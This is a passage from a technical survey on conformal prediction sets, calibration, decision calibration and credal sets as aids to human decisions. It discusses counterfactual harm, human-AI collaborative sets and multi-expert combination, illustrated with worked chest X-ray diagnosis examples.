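Zhang and Kamali provide better evidence, from a large preregistered online experiment that compared conformal sets with the model's top label and with a fixed number of top labels. On easy images, people with conformal sets did no better than people with the other displays, and sometimes did worse. On images unlike the training data, people with conformal sets did somewhat better, especially when the sets were small.

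This pattern makes sense if the top label is usually right on easy images, because the set then usually adds only wrong labels. On unfamiliar images, the top label is less reliable, and the other labels in the set are more likely to include the correct one. But coverage is also least reliable on these images.

Neither Cresswell and colleagues nor Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez gave any group a label with a calibrated confidence, such as "pneumonia, 85%", so we can't tell from their results whether a set is better advice than a probability.

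Both experiments also count every wrong label equally. Hullman and colleagues object to judging decisions this way, because some errors do more harm than others and a sensible decision can still turn out badly. A doctor who tests a patient for melanoma when psoriasis is more likely may be making the right choice. We would need experiments that assign utilities to outcomes to know whether sets help people choose better treatments.

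### When a set leads someone astray

Showing people prediction sets can raise their average accuracy while causing many errors by people who would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call such errors counterfactual harm. Accuracy with the system equals accuracy alone, minus the share of cases in which the system causes such harm, plus the share in which it leads someone who would have been wrong to the right answer.

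Suppose that doctors must choose from the set, and that they would diagnose 760 of 1,000 patients correctly without it.

| Sets shown | Sets that omit the truth | Doctors led astray | Doctors rescued | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 760 |
| Small | 100 | 60 | 150 | 850 |
| Larger | 25 | 15 | 75 | 820 |

Small sets give the most correct diagnoses, but with them 60 patients get a wrong diagnosis because of the system. A hospital might prefer the larger sets, for instance because it would be liable for errors the system introduced.

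#### How to bound the harm

The hospital cannot observe the same doctor diagnosing the same patient both with and without the set. Straitouri and colleagues get around this with a monotonicity assumption. If a doctor who is right without help would also be right with any set that contains the truth, harm can occur only when

- the doctor would have been right alone, and
- the set omits the truth.

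The hospital can count such cases using only unaided diagnoses. It gives a case a loss of 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Enlarging the sets never increases this loss, so conformal risk control applies. With 999 calibration patients and a limit of 2%, the hospital picks the smallest sets for which at most 19 patients have a loss of 1.

Straitouri and colleagues used human predictions from two studies and found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. Showing every label would prevent all harm but give no help.

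The bound depends on the assumption that a set containing the truth never misleads anyone. A doctor who would have correctly diagnosed pneumonia might see {Pneumonia, COVID-19} and switch to COVID-19. The method would not count this as harm. The bound is also an average, so the harm could fall mainly on the most skilled doctors, who have more correct diagnoses to lose.

Showing people a set may also harm their decisions mainly in certain kinds of case. In Cresswell and colleagues' object task, the model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones. For these objects, people shown conformal sets tended to do worse than people without help.

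### Building the set together

A system can reduce this risk by asking for the person's opinion first. In the procedure that Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, propose, a doctor lists the conditions they consider plausible, and the model then removes some and adds others. The final set should be as small as possible on average, subject to two limits:

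- If the doctor's set contains the truth, the final set omits it with probability at most ε.
- If the doctor's set omits the truth, the final set contains it with probability at least 1−δ.

Noorani and colleagues prove that, if the true probabilities are known, the best method uses two thresholds, one for conditions the doctor listed and one for the rest. Suppose the hospital keeps listed conditions with a probability of at least 0.05 and adds others with a probability of at least 0.20. The doctor lists {Pneumonia, Lung Opacity}, and the model gives pneumonia 0.70, COVID-19 0.25, lung opacity 0.03 and a normal lung 0.02. The final set is {Pneumonia, COVID-19}.

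To set the thresholds, the hospital splits its calibration patients by whether the doctor's set contained the correct answer, and applies the usual conformal calculation to each group. Both limits then hold under exchangeability.

#### Smaller sets with higher coverage

Noorani and colleagues built "human" sets from the labels people most often chose for distorted photographs. They also used a medical dataset of synthetic patients, where a rule-based diagnostic system stood in for the doctor.

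| Task and model | Human set: coverage, size | Joint set: coverage, size | Model alone: coverage, size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, image classifier | 80%, 2.00 | 90%, 1.49 | 91%, 1.65 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4o | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-5 | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |

The photograph result follows from the two limits. The joint set kept about 95% of the truths in the human sets and recovered about 70% of the others, so its coverage was 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90. (Noorani and colleagues list 0.70 as δ, but the numbers fit only if it is 1−δ.)

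These tests measured only the sets. Nobody saw a joint set and then chose a label, so the tests do not show that joint sets would make people more accurate.

#### When people change how they propose

Doctors who learn that the model will shorten their lists may start to list more conditions. If they do, the calibration patients are no longer exchangeable with new ones. Noorani and colleagues therefore adjust the thresholds after each case, much as conformal decision theory adjusts caution. Each case changes only one threshold, which is the one for listed conditions if the doctor's set contained the truth and the one for unlisted conditions otherwise.

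The error rates approach their targets whatever the doctors do, though they may do so very slowly. With a step size of 0.1 and 1−δ = 0.70, the bound guarantees a recovery rate within one percentage point of the target after about 1,070 cases in which the doctor's set omitted the correct answer. A doctor who omits it for 5% of patients would need to see more than 21,000 patients to reach that many cases.

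### Working through several rounds

People often question an AI system's answer and ask again. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the procedure to such conversations. In each round, the person proposes a set, the model replies with its own, and both can add messages.

The definition of harm is less obvious here. Harm could mean that the model's set omits the true answer when that answer is in the person's latest set, when the person has proposed it twice in a row, or when the person has ever proposed it. The user chooses the definition. A broader one protects more of the person's ideas but tends to make the model's sets larger.

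The method adjusts its thresholds after each problem. After T problems, the share in which the model breaks the harm rule is at most

ε + (1+η)/(ηT),

where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, the second term is 11/T, or 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 problems. The same bound holds for failures to supply an answer that the person was missing. These are shares of all problems. If people propose the right answer in only half of them, a 5% limit lets the model drop it in 10% of the cases where they had it.

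#### A study with live participants

Noorani and colleagues tested the method with 50 people, who worked through 1,000 problems in total. Participants saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three consecutive numbers. An assistant using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model analysed a noisy copy of the image and replied with a set. Participants then saw the image again for half a second, revised their range, received another set and gave a final range.

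The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three assistants.

| Assistant | Limit on dropping the person's right answer | Limit on failing to supply a missing one |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

With assistant A, people who started with the right answer abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the assistant kept it and 35.3% of the time when the assistant dropped it. With assistant B, people who started with a wrong range found the right answer 35.8% of the time when the assistant supplied it and 6.4% of the time otherwise.

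Some of these gaps may arise because the assistant probably dropped the right answer more often on confusing images, where people would have been less sure anyway. Comparing the assistants avoids this problem because the researchers assigned them at random. People abandoned right answers more often with B than with A, and recovered from wrong ones more often with A than with C. So the limits affected what people decided, although there were only about 17 people per assistant.

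Every participant had an assistant, so the study cannot show whether people did better than they would have alone. The guarantee also covers only the model's sets. Even when assistant A kept the right answer in its set, about one in 20 people who had first chosen that answer switched away from it.

### Combining several experts

A hospital could also ask several doctors and use the set to decide whose answers to trust. Bary and colleagues choose one expert for each deferred case, while Paat and Shen (2025) choose a group of experts for every case in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*.

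1. Each expert gives an initial answer.
2. The method drops experts whose answer is outside the prediction set.
3. It uses the remaining answers, and each expert's record of past errors, to find the best-supported label in the set.
4. It keeps the experts whose answers favour that label. They choose again, this time only from the set, and the majority decides.

Suppose the set is {Pneumonia, COVID-19} and three doctors give answers. The first, who tells the two conditions apart 80% of the time, answers pneumonia. The second, who does so 90% of the time, answers COVID-19. The third answers normal, which is not in the set, so the method drops that doctor. The first doctor's answer gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of pneumonia, and the second's gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of COVID-19, so the method keeps only the second doctor.

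Paat and Shen tested the method in simulations based on real people's labels for small photographs in ten categories. With five experts and the strongest of three image models, the method was 98.5% accurate. One expert choosing from conformal sets was 97.7% accurate, compared with 96.3% for the model alone and about 95.2% for one expert alone.

They also derive a lower bound on accuracy, which is 1−α times the probability that the experts' combined odds favour the truth. They prove that using the set gives a better bound than using all the labels, assuming that α is 0 and that experts err independently. But when α is exactly 0, split conformal prediction puts every label in the set. In the simulations α was 0.1% or less, and with 1,000 calibration images the sets averaged almost four of the ten labels.

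Independence is doubtful for X-rays, because all five doctors may miss the same faint sign of pneumonia. The method also saves no work, since it can choose among the experts only after all of them have examined the case. A hospital would pay for five readings of each X-ray and would need to weigh the gain in accuracy against the other work those doctors could do.

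## When are probabilities a better basis for action than a set?

The classifier in the X-ray examples gives each condition a probability, and the hospital turns these probabilities into a set before the doctor sees them. The hospital could show the doctor the probabilities instead. If they are calibrated, a doctor who wants the highest average utility should prefer them. But calibration takes a lot of data when there are many possible outcomes.

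### Why best response to a calibrated forecast is optimal

With calibrated forecasts, no policy that uses only the forecast has a higher expected utility than best response. Kiyani and colleagues trace this result to 1997 work by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra. The proof uses u(a,v) for the expected utility of action a if the forecast v is true.

1. Take all the cases with the same forecast v. Calibration means that each outcome occurs among them as often as v indicates, so the average utility of any action a over these cases is u(a,v).
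2. Best response takes the action with the highest u(a,v). Any other policy takes a different action in these cases, or a random mixture of actions, and neither can have a higher average.
3. This is true for every v, so it is true of the average over all cases.

The result also applies to sets. Once the hospital fixes its threshold, the forecast determines the set, so a policy based on the set is also a policy based on the forecast.

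#### Two forecasts with the same set

Suppose half of a clinic's patients receive forecast A and half receive forecast B. Quarantine is a poor choice for both groups, so the table leaves it out.

| Forecast | Normal | Pneumonia | No action | Antibiotics | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 8.00 | 3.60 | 4.60 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 5.20 | 5.84 | 5.44 |

If a condition enters the set when its probability is at least 0.12, both forecasts give {Normal, Pneumonia}. They also rank the two conditions in the same order, so listing the set's members by probability would not distinguish A from B. But the best response is no action for A and antibiotics for B, which gives an average utility of 6.92.

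A doctor who applies maximin to the set tests everyone and averages 5.02. A doctor who knows from experience that 34% of patients with this set have pneumonia takes no action for anyone and averages 6.60. So most of the loss in this example comes from maximin, and only 0.32 comes from replacing the forecast with a set.

#### Other agents and other evidence

The proof works for any utility table, so one calibrated forecast can serve many agents. As Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, a company may sell the same model to healthcare providers with different treatments and losses, and a single provider's options may change over time.

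A set built for one utility table can mislead someone who has a different one. In an earlier example, risk-averse calibration left normal lungs out of a patient's set although their probability was 0.30. A surgeon who will operate only if the lungs are normal would wrongly conclude from the set that this patient is certainly ill.

Probabilities are also easier to combine with other evidence. In the previous section, 5% of the patients with the set {Pneumonia} had COVID-19. Of those, 80% said that someone at home had it too, compared with about 1% of the patients without COVID-19. A doctor who has the forecast and knows these two rates can multiply the forecast odds of COVID-19 by the ratio of the rates, and find that a patient who says yes has about an 80% chance of having it. The doctor can't do this with only the set, because it doesn't give the starting odds.

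### How much data calibration needs

To check calibration directly, the hospital has to compare each forecast the model can make with the outcomes of the cases that received it. If probabilities are rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 286 possible forecasts for four conditions, 92,378 for ten and about 20 million for twenty. With 100 labelled cases for each forecast, even four conditions would require 28,600 cases.

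A better method does not remove the problem. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓₚ Error* (2025) reports that, for one natural measure of distance from calibration, even testing whether a model is perfectly calibrated requires a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Weaker measures of calibration error require far fewer cases.

Best response can do badly when forecasts are not calibrated. Suppose a group of patients each have a forecast of 0.90 for a normal lung and 0.10 for pneumonia, but half of them have pneumonia. Under best response, they all go home. The forecasts imply an average utility of 9, but the actual average is 5, and antibiotics would have given 6.

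A forecast can also be calibrated without being useful. A model that gave every patient the previous section's base rates, including 0.60 for a normal lung, would be perfectly calibrated. The best-response rule would then send every patient home, including the 40% who are ill, for an average utility of 6.1.

Conformal sets avoid the data problem because they need only a modest number of calibration cases to have marginal coverage, whatever the model. By the equivalence theorem, an agent that wants a utility it can reach with probability 1−α also loses nothing by acting on a well-designed set. But this argument compares marginal coverage, which is a single average, with full calibration, which is a separate requirement for every forecast. A fairer comparison would use a weaker requirement than full calibration.

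### Decision calibration

Zhao and colleagues introduced a weaker requirement called decision calibration. Georgy Noarov and colleagues use a slightly stronger version. For a single utility table, cases are grouped by the action that best response selects, and within each group the average forecast probability of each outcome must equal the outcome's actual frequency. The hospital then has to check four groups of patients, one for each action, instead of 286 forecasts.

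Decision-calibrated forecasts can still be wrong in detail. Suppose best response selects antibiotics for 200 patients.

| Patients | Forecast for pneumonia | Forecast for COVID-19 | Actually have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 60 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 100 |
| All 200 | 0.80 on average | 0.20 on average | 160 |

The average forecast is right for the group, so the expected utilities of antibiotics (8.6), testing (7.2) and quarantine (4.4) are also right. The doctor therefore can't gain by switching the whole group from antibiotics to either alternative. But someone who knew the last column would test the 100 patients whose forecast was more confident, raising their average utility from 7.2 to 7.4.

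#### Why best response is still a good rule

An agent that knows only that its forecasts are decision-calibrated cannot tell which patients to switch. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that best response is the maximin policy for such an agent, meaning that it has the highest worst-case expected utility over all the distributions that decision calibration allows.

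1. No policy can guarantee more than V. The forecasts might be fully calibrated, in which case nothing does better than best response, which then has an average utility of V.
2. Best response always achieves V. In each group of patients who receive the same action, the average forecast is right, so the average utility is what the forecasts predict.

The same argument works if the forecasts meet further requirements, so extra calibration never makes best response a worse choice by this standard. The argument also covers several agents at once. If one hospital has four actions and another has three, the forecasts have to be right on average in seven groups.

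Zhu and colleagues require sets to have action-conditional coverage. Decision calibration is the equivalent requirement for probabilities, and it has the same difficulty with rare actions. If best response recommends quarantine for 1% of patients, the hospital needs about 10,000 labelled cases to get 100 in that group.

#### Recalibrating for agents not known in advance

A company that sells a model may not know its customers' utilities, so Zhao and colleagues aim for decision calibration under every utility table with at most K actions.

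1. Search for the division of the forecasts into K groups with the largest average errors. The search covers only divisions that best response could produce under some utility table.
2. Shift the forecasts in each group by that group's average error.
3. Stop when no division has a total error above the chosen tolerance.

Decision calibration needs a number of labelled cases that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes, but searching for the worst division of cases into groups is harder. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can check decision calibration for all such agents in time polynomial in the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues replace the sharp boundaries between groups with smooth ones and search by gradient descent, which works in practice but may miss the worst division. A hospital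 that knows its own utilities can skip this search because it already knows the groups.

The method was tested on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. In an example with two actions, treating and not treating, the actual loss was generally much greater than forecast. After recalibration, the two nearly matched. Across 500 randomly generated loss tables with three actions, the gap between predicted and actual loss shrank, but the decisions improved only slightly. The main benefit was that a hospital could know in advance roughly how much it would lose. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, the method still helped with 1,000 outcomes and 40,000 recalibration images, though less than with fewer outcomes.

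Zhao and colleagues stress that this gives the hospital a guarantee about its patients as a group. The hospital cannot give each patient the same guarantee.

### Acting on weaker calibration

If forecasts are not fully decision calibrated, an agent can still choose the action with the highest worst-case expected utility over the distributions that remain possible. Kiyani and colleagues show that this maximin policy is a best response to an adjusted forecast.

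The adjustment is simple when a hospital has calibrated its forecasts only in bins. Suppose it knows that forecasts of pneumonia between 0.30 and 0.60 are right on average, that their average is 0.42, and that the only alternative is a normal lung. The maximin policy uses 0.42 for every patient in the bin and takes no action, even when the best response to a patient's own forecast of 0.55 would be antibiotics. With a single bin for all patients, the policy ignores the individual forecasts altogether.

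Training alone provides some calibration. If a neural network has a linear final layer and training has minimised its squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts. Kiyani and colleagues derived the maximin policy for this case and tested it on staffing a bicycle-sharing scheme and investing in Californian housing.

| Average utility | Bicycles: best response | Bicycles: maximin policy | Housing: best response | Housing: maximin policy |
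|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Outcomes chosen to hurt best response | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The maximin policy lost 2% of the utility on bicycles and 4% on housing, but gained 5% and 7% in the hostile cases. Kiyani and colleagues constructed those cases from the theory, so the gains show what the policy protects against but not how often an agent would face such cases.

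### Conformal predictive distributions

Conformal methods can also produce distributions. A conformal predictive distribution keeps the rank of every possible value of a numerical outcome, while a split conformal set uses only one threshold. Together, the ranks behave like a cumulative distribution. As in the argument for coverage, the true outcome is equally likely to fall at any rank.

The method works only for numbers, so it can't predict a diagnosis directly. In *Conformal predictive decision making*, Vovk and Bendtsen (2017) avoid this limitation by predicting utilities, which are numbers.

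1. For each action, replace the outcome of every past case with the utility the action would have had.
2. Build a conformal predictive distribution for the action's utility in the new case.
3. Choose the action whose distribution has the highest mean.

One simple way to build the distribution is to add each of the model's errors on held-out data to its predicted utility. Suppose a model predicts a utility of 8 for antibiotics and 7 for testing, but its predictions for held-out patients were too high by 1.5 on average for antibiotics and right for testing. The corrected means are 6.5 and 7, so the agent orders a test.

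Vovk and Bendtsen tested their method on a dataset of mushrooms. Eating an edible mushroom has a utility of 1, eating a poisonous one −10, leaving an edible one 0 and leaving a poisonous one 1. With very few training examples, the method had a higher average utility than eating every mushroom that a simple classifier labelled edible. Its advantage shrank as the training set grew towards 20 examples. The classifier rule is a weak baseline because it ignores the utilities. With calibrated probabilities, the best rule would be to eat a mushroom only if its probability of being edible was above 11/12.

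Vovk and Bendtsen prove that the method's expected utility approaches the best possible as the amount of data grows, provided the predictive distributions converge to the true ones for every data distribution. *Universally consistent predictive distributions* (2017) constructs a conformal system with this property but leaves more natural and practical ones to future work. The small-sample guarantee covers only the predictive distributions, not the decisions. Vovk and Bendtsen warn that an action may look good by chance when the list of actions is very long.

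Later evidence is mixed. *Conformal Predictive Decision Making* (Lanngren, Toremark and Hallberg Szabadváry, 2025) used synthetic data to compare the method with Bayesian decision-making and with acting on a single predicted value. The online version, which updates after each case, generally did worse than both, though there were signs that it performed better with noisy data and skewed utilities. The inductive version, which uses held-out data, consistently did better than both.

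### Credal sets learned from data

A predicted probability of 0.995 that a lung is normal might be based on thousands of similar X-rays or on a handful. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) represents this difference in evidence with a credal set for each case.

The method builds the credal set by comparing a new case with the training cases, using features that a neural network has learned, and giving more weight to similar cases. The weighted frequencies of the outcomes give a best estimate, and the set contains every distribution that explains the weighted cases nearly as well. When there are few similar cases, many distributions meet this standard, so the set is large. For example, suppose the agent keeps every probability of pneumonia that makes the observed cases at least 5% as likely as the best estimate does. After ten similar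 patients without pneumonia, it keeps every probability up to 26%. After 100 such patients, it keeps only those up to 3%.

#### Losses above a threshold

Löhr and colleagues want to keep the *conditional value at risk* low, which is the average loss in the worst share τ of cases. Unlike value at risk, it depends on how bad those cases are. Suppose a patient has a 0.97 probability of a normal lung and 0.01 of each other condition. Under the harsher loss table, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 2.9, compared with 5.87 for testing, and a loss of 0 with probability 0.97. But in the worst 5% of cases, sending the patient home has an average loss of 2.9/0.05 = 58, compared with 6 for testing.

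An agent can minimise this quantity over a whole population by choosing a threshold v and counting only the part of each loss above v. The rule of Löhr and colleagues applies Γ-maximin to these excess losses. It finds each action's highest expected excess loss over the credal set and chooses the action for which this is lowest.

Suppose the estimate is 0.995 for a normal lung and 0.005 for pneumonia, the credal set allows any probability of pneumonia up to 0.03, and v is 5.

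| What the agent uses | No action | Testing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, full losses | 0.50 | 5.99 | No action |
| Credal set, full losses | 3.00 | 6.00 | No action |
| Estimate, losses above 5 | 0.48 | 1.00 | No action |
| Credal set, losses above 5 | 2.85 | 1.00 | Testing |

Here the credal set and the threshold change the decision only in combination.

The agent uses the same threshold v for every case and chooses it with held-out data. For each candidate v, the agent applies the rule to those data, records the actual losses and estimates their conditional value at risk. It keeps the v with the lowest estimate.

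Several familiar rules are special cases.

| Credal set | τ = 1 | τ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | Best response | Minimax loss over outcomes the estimate allows |
| Several distributions | Γ-maximin on full losses | Minimax loss over outcomes that some distribution allows |
| Every distribution | Minimax loss over all outcomes | Minimax loss over all outcomes |

#### Results

Löhr and colleagues first tested the credal sets without the decision rule. As they corrupted images of blood cells more severely, the classifier's accuracy fell and their sets grew, while other methods' sets barely grew. Their sets were also the best at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The probability that an unfamiliar image had higher uncertainty than a familiar one was 0.93 to 0.98 on four datasets, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for the best alternatives.

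They then tested the whole method on tissue images, both clean and at five levels of corruption, with τ at 1%, 5% and 20%. Its conditional value at risk was no higher than any competitor's. Its average loss was slightly higher under mild corruption and lower under severe corruption.

In these tests, the "action" was the list of probabilities the system reported, and the loss was high when the true class was given a low probability. The tests therefore do not show that a doctor would choose better treatments. The reported probabilities are also deliberately distorted. With a threshold of 0.5 and true probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, the rule reports about 0.61 and 0.39. An agent with a different attitude to risk should not use these figures as a forecast.

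The reinforcement learning test did involve actions. A simulated car could take a short route through three hazardous squares or a longer, safe one. The short route had a higher expected reward but ended in a crash about 27% of the time. The agents had to plan from a fixed dataset with only a few observations of each hazardous square.

- An agent that maximised expected reward under its best estimates always took the short route.
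- An agent that minimised conditional value at risk under the same estimates took it while it had few observations of the hazard.
- The agent with credal sets never took it and never crashed.

The agent without credal sets failed because its data might contain no crashes, in which case it estimated the risk as zero. If the three squares are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about 10% of the time, and five observations of a square will include no crash 59% of the time. This comparison is good evidence for credal sets when data are scarce. The crash rate alone is weaker evidence, since an agent that always took the detour would do just as well.

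Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their sets can have a formal guarantee like that of conformal prediction. The sets also depend on the network's features. If the network represents a rare disease in the same way as a healthy lung, the credal set will be small and wrong.

### When each report is preferable

Calibrated probabilities are more useful than a set when the agent cares about average utility, when several agents with different utilities will use the same prediction, or when the agent has other evidence to combine with the prediction. They are most realistic to obtain when there are few possible outcomes and plenty of labelled cases.

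When there are many outcomes but only a short, known list of actions, the hospital can aim for decision calibration. It can partly check this on held-out patients by comparing the predicted and actual average utility for each recommended action. Utilities between 0 and 10 have a standard deviation of at most 5, so with 400 patients per action, the standard error of the actual average is at most 0.25. If the predicted and actual averages differ by much more than that, the doctor should not simply follow the best response.

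A prediction set is preferable when the agent needs a limit on how often its utility falls below a stated level, when there is no assurance that the model's probabilities are reliable, or when calibration data are too scarce to check them. In the chest X-ray experiment, for instance, best response to recalibrated probabilities meant taking no action for most of the COVID-19 patients. If the utilities understate the harm of missed cases, correcting them may be enough.

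A learned credal set suits an agent that will meet unfamiliar cases in which a mistake could be disastrous. Calibration and coverage can both fail on new kinds of case, and a single forecast or a conformal set may not reflect the added uncertainty. However, using a learned credal set means relying on the network's measure of similarity, without a guarantee.

A hospital can sometimes give a doctor both probabilities and a set. If it reports the forecast together with the conformal threshold, the doctor can work out the set from the two.
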